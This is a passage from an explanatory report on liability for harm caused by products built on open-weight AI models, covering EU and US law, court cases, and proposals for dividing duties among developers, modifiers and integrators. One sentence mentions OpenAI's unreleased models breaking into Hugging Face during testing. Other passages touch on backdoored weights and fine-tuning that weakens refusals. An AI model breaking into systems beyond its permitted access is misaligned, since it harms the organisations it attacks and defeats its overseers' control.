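The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...". If this exclusion covers a developer that gives its weights away, the app company is still liable for the whole product, including the weights, but the developer isn't. The developer's liability therefore depends largely on whether a company such as Google or Meta is acting commercially when it publishes a free model.

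The reading that favours developers relies on the recitals. Under them, putting free software on an open repository doesn't normally count as placing it on the market, but supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or uses personal data for unrelated purposes. Google publishes Gemma 4 free of charge under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. On this reading, a free download stays outside the directive even if its publisher makes money elsewhere.

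The opposite reading starts from the directive's definitions, under which a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. The recitals give the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. A developer might likewise release weights to attract customers to its paid service or cloud. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that the directive applies fully when a company distributes open weights as part of a commercial offering. Wagner reads the exclusion even more narrowly, as protecting private individuals who write software in their spare time rather than open-source software as a type of product.

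inno3's *Open Source and AI* lists several cases that remain unclear, including a company that publishes a free version beside a paid one, and a large technology company that pays an employee to maintain a free project. Either could describe the release of an open-weight model.

Developers also have to show that their weights are free and open-source software. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared. Weights are not source code, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* finds no consensus on how open-source principles apply to them. Some licences also restrict how models can be used, which makes the argument harder. The Open Source Initiative (2025) complained that very large companies call their models open source despite such restrictions, citing Meta's ban on using Llama to train other AI systems.

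The second reading is stronger when the developer also sells access to the model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. Moonshot's licence also requires some companies to make a separate agreement. A non-profit institute such as Ai2, which publishes its data and code as well as its weights, has a much better claim to the exclusion. Google's free release of Gemma 4 is somewhere in between. The Court of Justice may have to decide such cases, and until then an integrator shouldn't count on sharing liability with the developer.

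### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Marta's hospital costs and lost earnings qualify because they result from a physical injury.

A job applicant whom the recruitment assistant wrongly ranks last has no such injury, but has lost a chance of a salary and may have suffered discrimination. The recitals state that purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves lead to liability under the directive. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression could try to claim for it, but would have to show that the assistant was unsafe and had caused the illness.

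The applicant can still use other laws. Discrimination law applies to the employer and possibly the agency. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of their data, and national law may allow a negligence claim. However, the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to these claims.

The same gap affects people who lose money through an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear any resulting losses if they gave an agent their login details. In Europe, the directive would not make the agent's seller repay that money.

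### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped people with such claims, but it later withdrew the proposal. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have simplified.

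The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some members of the European Parliament and some governments resisted, but the Commission confirmed its decision that summer (Euronews, 2025). The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025).

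*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dispute returned to the Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the law to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already has a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. Virkkunen had also said that month that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

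Neither side's argument quite fits the existing law. The phone charger comparison leaves out the new product liability directive, which already treats AI software much like a charger when it injures somebody. The more serious gaps in the law concern financial loss, discrimination, and harm during testing before a product reaches the market, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models. The AI Act doesn't fill these gaps, because it imposes duties and fines but doesn't give the people harmed a right to compensation.

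The withdrawn proposal would have only partly filled these gaps. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law but would not have created a new right to sue, and Wagner saw no urgent need for it. A rejected applicant could have obtained the assistant's test results more easily but would still have needed a national law that covered the loss.

### Component suppliers in US law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many states have a component-parts doctrine, which limits when the supplier of a part is liable for the finished product. In Florida, a supplier is liable in two situations:

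- The part itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm.

A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in building the app. Publishing general instructions or fine-tuning software, as happened with Muse Spark Open, probably doesn't count as taking a substantial part, because the same help is available to everybody. In one case, a court held that a supplier didn't take a substantial part just by designing car seats together with the carmaker. A developer that sent engineers to fine-tune the model for the medicines app and helped design its safety checks would face a much greater risk of liability.

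Marta could also argue that the weights themselves were defective. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, because courts are generally reluctant to call a part defective if it is dangerous only in a use that the buyer chose, and the developer may never have offered the model for medical advice. A hidden backdoor would make a stronger case, because it is a fault whatever the model is used for.

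### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The closest US decision involves Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, used the app heavily and died by suicide in February 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The decision came at an early stage, when a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true.

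The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions in it. Marta would face a similar distinction in an American court. She could probably sue over an app designed without a check for dangerous combinations of medicines, but a claim about the wording of one answer would be weaker.

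The defendants also invoked the constitutional protection of free speech, but the judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech.

Garcia alleged that Google was liable as a component maker because the founders had developed the underlying model there and Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology and the computing power the app needed. The judge found these allegations sufficient under both parts of the Florida rule. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped its partner distribute a defective product, partly because Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of such models. Google strongly disagreed and denied creating any component of the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

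The judge wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. Developers of open-weight models could cite this in their defence, but it fits published research better than published weights. A company that reads a paper and builds a similar model doesn't have Google's work in its product, whereas one that downloads Gemma 4 puts Google's own files into its app.

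The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never went to trial. The ruling shows that one court was willing to consider a claim against a model's supplier, but it doesn't establish that Google was liable.

Other recent cases concern different companies in the supply chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court allowed a claim to proceed that the supplier of a tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. An American applicant may therefore have a claim against the recruitment firm for the kind of loss the EU's directive does not cover. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. None of these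 cases involved a product built on weights that another company had published.

### One injury, four possible causes

The source of the fault makes little difference to Marta's claim against the app company, but a large difference to her chances against everyone else. The table covers the case where the new directive applies in the EU and an American court accepts the app as a product.

| Where the fault lay | European Union | United States |
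|---|---|---|
| The original weights: the model treats ibuprofen as safe with blood thinners | The app company is liable. The developer may be too, unless the free-software exclusion applies or the app's design caused the defect | The app company is probably liable. The developer is liable only if the court finds the weights themselves defective |
| The fine-tuning: the original model gave the right warning and the fine-tuned one doesn't | The app company is liable. The developer can argue that the defect arose after release | The app company is probably liable. The developer is at risk only if it took a substantial part in the work |
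| The memory: the app kept an outdated note that Marta had stopped taking the blood thinner | The app company is liable. A commercial supplier of the memory software may be too, if that software was defective | The app company is probably liable. The component-parts doctrine applies to the memory supplier |
| An unpatched server: an intruder used a known flaw to switch off the app's safety check | The app company is liable despite the attack. The maker of the serving software has a good defence if it had published a fix | Marta has a strong negligence claim against the app company, especially if it knew about the flaw |

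To find out which row applies, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. Open weights make this easier because an expert can download the same model years later and test it, whereas the operator of a hosted model may have changed or retired it. The expert would also need the fine-tuned weights, the exact question, the memories that the app retrieved and the settings it used, all of which only the app company can have kept.

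Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the expert would have to ask the question many times. Suppose the original model gives the dangerous answer in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the fine-tuned one in 140. If the fine-tuning added errors and removed none, it accounts for 138 of the 140, or about 99%, and almost certainly caused Marta's injury. If the numbers were 60 and 100, the fine-tuning would account for only 40%, so the fault was more likely in the original weights. Repeating the test without the stored memories would show whether an outdated note caused the dangerous answer. Server logs could reveal an intruder, if the intruder couldn't delete them.

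In the EU, Marta may not need this analysis, because the app company is liable for the whole product. The app company needs it if it wants to recover the money. The directive leaves recourse mostly to national law. Its one special rule lets the maker of a software component rule out recourse by contract if the maker was a small business when it put the component on the market. Bertuzzi suggests that large AI companies could ask for similar waivers in their licences.

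The licence may already have this effect for downloaded weights. Under a liability clause like Apache 2.0's, the app company that paid Marta might be unable to recover that money from the developer, even if Marta could have claimed from the developer directly. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter advised developers, through Bertuzzi, to negotiate promises of compensation where they can and consider insurance for the rest. The app company had nobody to negotiate with when it downloaded the model, so it would probably have to rely on insurance.

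## Where should responsibility lie?

At least in the EU, the company that sold Marta's app is liable for her injury even if the fault was in weights it could not inspect or repair. But people disagree about who should have to prevent such harm. The dispute grew in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models and some US officials considered restricting Chinese ones. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, compared open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. NVIDIA, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

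The four main positions are that each organisation should answer for its own choices, that most duties should fall on the developer, that most duties should attach to the finished product, and that duties should be divided in advance by role.

### Each organisation answers for its own choices

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing system Drupal, argued in *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on his website dri.es, that whoever controlled a decision should answer for it because they could have changed the outcome. A model only generates output, and people decide what data it can read, which tools it can use and whether somebody must approve its actions. One company makes many of these decisions for a hosted model, whereas open weights divide them among several organisations. Several organisations can therefore be responsible for the same incident, each for a different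 missed chance to prevent it.

He would make developers responsible for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, integrators for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. His precedent is the Drupal project, which isn't responsible when someone uses its software to run a fraudulent website but is responsible for how it handles a reported security flaw. He would regulate AI much as governments regulate driving. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

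Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly systemic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. In July he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually.

However, a company can control a decision without knowing enough to make it well. The recruitment firm controls the fine-tuning of its model, but if it doesn't know that harmless training data can weaken refusals, it has no reason to try to prevent this. A recruiter who is allowed to overrule the assistant also has little real control if they see only a ranking and have two hundred applications to get through.

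Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) develop this objection in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, research that Microsoft helped to fund. They argue that regulation assumes the responsible party knows the risks and can control them, but that this knowledge often doesn't reach the company using an AI system, for three reasons. Suppliers keep it to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Some suppliers don't know they have created a risk. Other risks come from combining several suppliers' technology and appear only in use.

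Buytaert can partly answer this, because he asks for "meaningful" control and accepts that control isn't all that matters. A developer that finds a weakness and chooses not to publish it should share responsibility for the result, and so should an integrator that could have found the weakness with a day of testing. Reed and colleagues would similarly hold the company that uses the AI mainly responsible, but give the others a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

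Neither proposal assigns responsibility for a fault that nobody knew about and that arose only when the parts were combined. The law needs a default rule for these cases, such as strict liability for whoever sells the finished product.

### Developers carry the first duties

The case for starting with developers is that they decide whether to release a model, and nobody can withdraw every copy afterwards. Integrators can't make up for a careless release, because they can't find a fault by inspecting the weights and usually can't repair it without retraining. A fault in popular weights can also cause failures in many products at once, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai.

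Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a version of this position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He wants mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model won't behave as its developers intend). The tests would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to launch attacks are not legitimate American businesses.

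Amodei disputes the industry letter's assertion that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. He would settle the question by testing, and Buytaert also wants developers to test their models. The main difference is that Buytaert would allow publication unless a government has strong evidence of danger, while Amodei would require the developer to help produce the evidence first.

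Critics see a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would gain from rules that slowed open ones. Amodei's exemption for less capable models answers much of this criticism for start-ups and universities, but less of it for a small company that trains a very capable model. A public body could test such models for free, which would reduce large companies' advantage.

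A developer also can't foresee everything that people will do with its model. Google couldn't have known that a particular firm would fine-tune Gemma 4 to rank warehouse workers. A developer can still prepare for tampering without knowing each use in advance. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release by fine-tuning and editing the weights, then measure the most dangerous abilities that a skilled team could bring out. A model that does little harm even after such changes is safer to publish, whatever people build with it.

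This reply works for weapons and hacking but not for unfair rankings or bad medical advice, which depend on the product. Amodei's tests would probably exempt the recruitment firm's small model. If developers are also to help with ordinary faults, they need lighter duties that cover more models, such as publishing known weaknesses and announcing corrections.

### Most duties fall on the finished product

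Whether a model is dangerous depends largely on its use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, point out that worries about a chatbot for medical screening may not apply to similar technology in a grammar checker. The integrator knows the product's purpose, users and tools, and can change the product after the first complaint. People who hold this position conclude that governments should write rules for medical apps and recruitment tools and mostly leave the weights unregulated.

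One objection is that developers would then do less and leave safety to the companies that build on their models. Two economic models help test this, although only one includes safety.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study a market with one model provider and two firms that sell competing products. The provider keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model for each firm on its own computers. It charges one fee per unit of training data and another each time a customer uses the product. Each unit of data raises the product's quality by one unit. The provider's computing costs and the firm's costs of preparing data both rise with the square of the amount. Demand for the first firm's product is

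*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ + *q*₁ − *a*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

where *p* is price and *q* is quality. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly customers react to differences in price and quality between the two firms. The provider sets its fees first. The firms then choose how much data to use, and after that they set their prices.

The researchers ask which policies increase consumer surplus, the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay. Making prices easier to compare raises *a*, and the firms cut their prices. But better quality then earns them less, so they want to buy less fine-tuning. The provider responds by lowering its fine-tuning fee, which makes up for some of the loss. Customers gain overall only if the costs of computing and data preparation are high. When these costs are low, firms already do a lot of fine-tuning, and customers lose more from the drop in quality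 than they gain from lower prices.

Making quality easier to compare raises *b*, which always benefits customers and the provider but reduces the firms' profits. Government subsidies for computing also benefit customers, but the benefit exceeds the public cost only when costs are low and the subsidy isn't too large. The paper recommends subsidies for fields with high data costs, such as healthcare and finance, although its mathematical results favour price competition there.

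Free weights change the economic model because the developer charges neither fee and each firm pays for its own computing. With these changes and *b* set to zero, the equations show that the effect of *a* on consumers still depends on costs. If *a* rises from 0 to 0.5, consumer surplus falls by 14% when the combined cost coefficient is 0.4 and rises by 28% when it is 1. But the developer has no fee to cut, so nothing offsets the firms' weaker interest in quality, and the findings about the provider's profits no longer apply. The original economic model is a somewhat better fit for an integrator that rents from a host, although many hosts can offer the same weights, while a closed AI model has only one owner.

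The finding about quality is the most useful one for the question of responsibility. It supports rules that make integrators publish honest test results, whether or not their weights are free. It doesn't show that product rules prevent harm, since Qian and colleagues measure neither safety nor liability. Consumer surplus also counts only customers. The recruitment assistant's customers are agencies, so the calculation leaves out any candidate the assistant wrongly rejects.

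Laufer and colleagues do include safety in their model. In the simplest version, a developer builds in an amount of safety *x*, and an integrator raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. If they share it equally and all other constants are 1, the developer's profit is *s*/2 − *x*² and the integrator's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *x*)². The table gives the results for four sets of rules.

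| Legal minimum for safety | Developer builds in | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the integrator | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect named in the paper's title. The developer knows that the law will force the integrator to reach 0.49, so it stops spending on safety. The integrator does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the law. The researchers prove that in this version, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak minimum has this effect.

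Supporters of product rules can reply that the minimum should be higher. Any minimum above the level that companies would reach without a law does make the product safer, as the third row shows, but the developer still contributes little and the integrator earns nothing. With minimums for both companies, the product is safest and each company earns more than it would without a law. Each is willing to invest more if it can rely on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance.

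This result, too, may not apply to free weights. In this model, a developer that gets no share of the integrator's revenue has no reason to invest in safety, so a weak product rule can't make it invest less. Any legal minimum for safety would make releasing the weights a loss for that developer, so it wouldn't release them. Real developers have other reasons to publish and to care about safety. For example, Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 and could lose customers if it became known for unsafe models.

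The model also assumes that an integrator can only add safety, but fine-tuning often removes some. This leaves out one of the best reasons to regulate integrators. Even so, the model is a fair warning against product rules that are too weak to change much and place no responsibility on developers.

### Duties divided by role

Another approach is to assign duties to roles before anything goes wrong. It assumes that no single organisation can manage the risks alone, and that roles are clear enough to name in a rule. Buytaert asks who controlled a particular decision, which may become clear only after an investigation, whereas under a rule based on roles a company can know what to do on the day it downloads the weights. A company with several roles has the duties of each, so the recruitment firm would have those of a modifier, a host and an integrator.

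The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in July 2024. The guidance distinguishes model providers, adapters (called modifiers in this report), hosting services and application developers. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, each has different ways to reduce risk, and each needs internal rules suited to its role because the model developer's controls don't come with the weights.

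The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, published in November 2026, adopts this division but is narrower. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the most advanced ones. It is also much more specific about release. A developer should place its model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if somebody removes the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
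- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer should release the model in stages, or only to approved users.
- **Red:** The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons. The developer should suspend the release.

The limits should be stricter for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because a closed model's operator can still block users. Z.ai released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more users got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues expect repositories and deployers to take over checking who uses a model, and how, after its release.

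Encouragingly, a company that publishes weights accepts stricter limits for open models. But the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai applies it to itself. The framework recommends detailed model cards with evaluation data, yet Z.ai reported no results on the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the series.

The framework also doesn't settle the hardest case, where somebody modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who bears responsibility then, and Z.ai has an obvious interest in the answer.

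This gap shows the main weakness of dividing duties by role. When four organisations share the duties, each can blame another, and the injured person has to work out which of them is right. Supporters can reply that the law can divide the work of preventing harm among several companies and still let the injured person claim full compensation from one of them, as the EU's product liability rules do. This protects people like Marta, but it doesn't help the many applicants whose losses those rules exclude.

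### Regulating modifiers directly or through developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) addresses the case that the framework leaves open. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who changes another company's model, either by altering the weights or by adding software that lets the model act as an agent. The recruitment firm does both, so it is a downstream developer. The paper does not cover companies that use a model unchanged. It compares three options that governments can use separately or together.

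A government can regulate modifiers directly. It could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer, and honest modifiers would know what the law requires. But there are many modifiers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models in March 2025, many apparently modified versions of others. Small companies would feel the costs most, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed.

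A government can instead require developers to reduce the risks of later modification. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the possible duties are impractical for open models. The first column below lists the duties they discuss, and the second shows how each applies to weights anyone can download.

| Duty for the developer | What it can achieve once the weights are public |
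|---|---|
| Test how modifications could increase risk | Works, if the developer does it before release |
| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Works, but only if set before release |
| Share information about abilities and limits | Works well, since anyone can read it |
| Prohibit dangerous modifications in the licence | Possible, but hard to enforce |
| Check who modifies the model | Possible at the first download, not for copies passed on |
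| Limit the amount of fine-tuning | Not possible |
| Monitor fine-tuning and cut off access | Not possible |

A developer could also avoid such rules by setting up a separate company to do the fine-tuning that it may not do itself.

The remaining option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies, without passing new regulation. This costs little and can deal with risks nobody has thought of yet. But guidance is easy to ignore, and a court can act only after somebody has suffered harm and managed to prove the cause.

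Williams and colleagues recommend immediate guidance, developer duties that cover later modifications, and direct rules for modifiers only if evidence of harm builds up. In 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modified model. Investigators rarely check whether an incident involved a modified model, so the true number could be higher.

If direct rules do become necessary, the researchers would apply them only to someone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly makes significant changes to its safeguards or has another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. That reason could be a warning from the developer, much greater ability in a dangerous field or the use of a large amount of computation. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control.

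This test is better targeted than the EU's threshold of a third of the original computation. Earlier research that Williams and colleagues cite found that most of the low-computation improvements it examined raised a model's scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, far below the EU's threshold.

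However, a rule based on what the modifier knew may discourage safety testing. A company that weakens a model's refusals by accident, as the recruitment firm might, falls outside the rule until it runs the tests that would reveal the problem. Requiring every modifier to repeat a standard set of safety tests would remove this incentive to avoid testing, and would cost far less than a full safety assessment.

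### What each actor can see

All four positions require organisations to know what happens elsewhere in the chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what an actor can see of the chain the "accountability horizon". The recruitment firm can see its own server and the developer's model card, but not who prepared the developer's training data or how a recruiter in one of the agencies uses the rankings. According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, most proposals for regulation assume that some organisation has power over the whole system, but often none does.

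*Position is Power* (2025) describes how each company in a chain can add its own system prompt without being able to see the others'. If a host told the model to keep its answers short and the recruitment firm told it to explain every ranking, the explanations might be too brief to be useful, and the firm would have no way of knowing why. Regulators face the same lack of visibility on a larger scale because, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, research documenting the actual relationships between organisations is still relatively underdeveloped.

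The table lists what would have to pass between organisations to extend this horizon.

| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everyone who downloads the weights | Test results, known weaknesses, what the training data contained, corrections |
| Modifier | Integrator, and the developer if possible | What it changed, with which data, and test results before and after |
| Host | Integrator | Its own system prompts and filters, numerical precision, notice of changes |
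| Integrator | Deployer | The product's limits, the reasons behind each result, what staff must check |
| Deployer | Integrator | Errors, complaints and unexpected uses |
| Integrator | Developer | Faults that appear to come from the original weights |
| Deployer | The people affected | That the organisation used AI, the main reason for the result, how to object |

Each position depends on some of these rows more than others. Under Buytaert's principle, the integrator needs information from the developer and the host to have real control. It needs the same information under rules for the product, because it can't meet a demanding safety standard with a model it knows nothing about. If developers carry the first duties, they have to hear about faults that appear after release, or they will repeat those faults in the next model. Dividing responsibility by role requires a record of who changed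 what, so that a company can't blame someone else for its own fault.

Information passes down the chain much more easily than up it. A developer can publish a document once for everyone, but it doesn't know who uses its weights, and an integrator has little reason to report a fault that might embarrass it. The integrator's evidence may also consist of logs full of candidates' personal data. Some of the guidance that Williams and colleagues propose would help. Developers would label each version clearly and provide a way to report incidents, and modifiers would choose only models whose developers do both. A standard report form with no personal data would make reporting easier for a small firm.

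Some facts are too dangerous to publish in full. A precise description of how to defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers as much as integrators, so developers might share it only with companies they have checked. Other facts are unknown until somebody tests for them. Only the medicines app company can test how its fine-tuned model, its memory and its list of drug interactions work together, because no other company has that combination.
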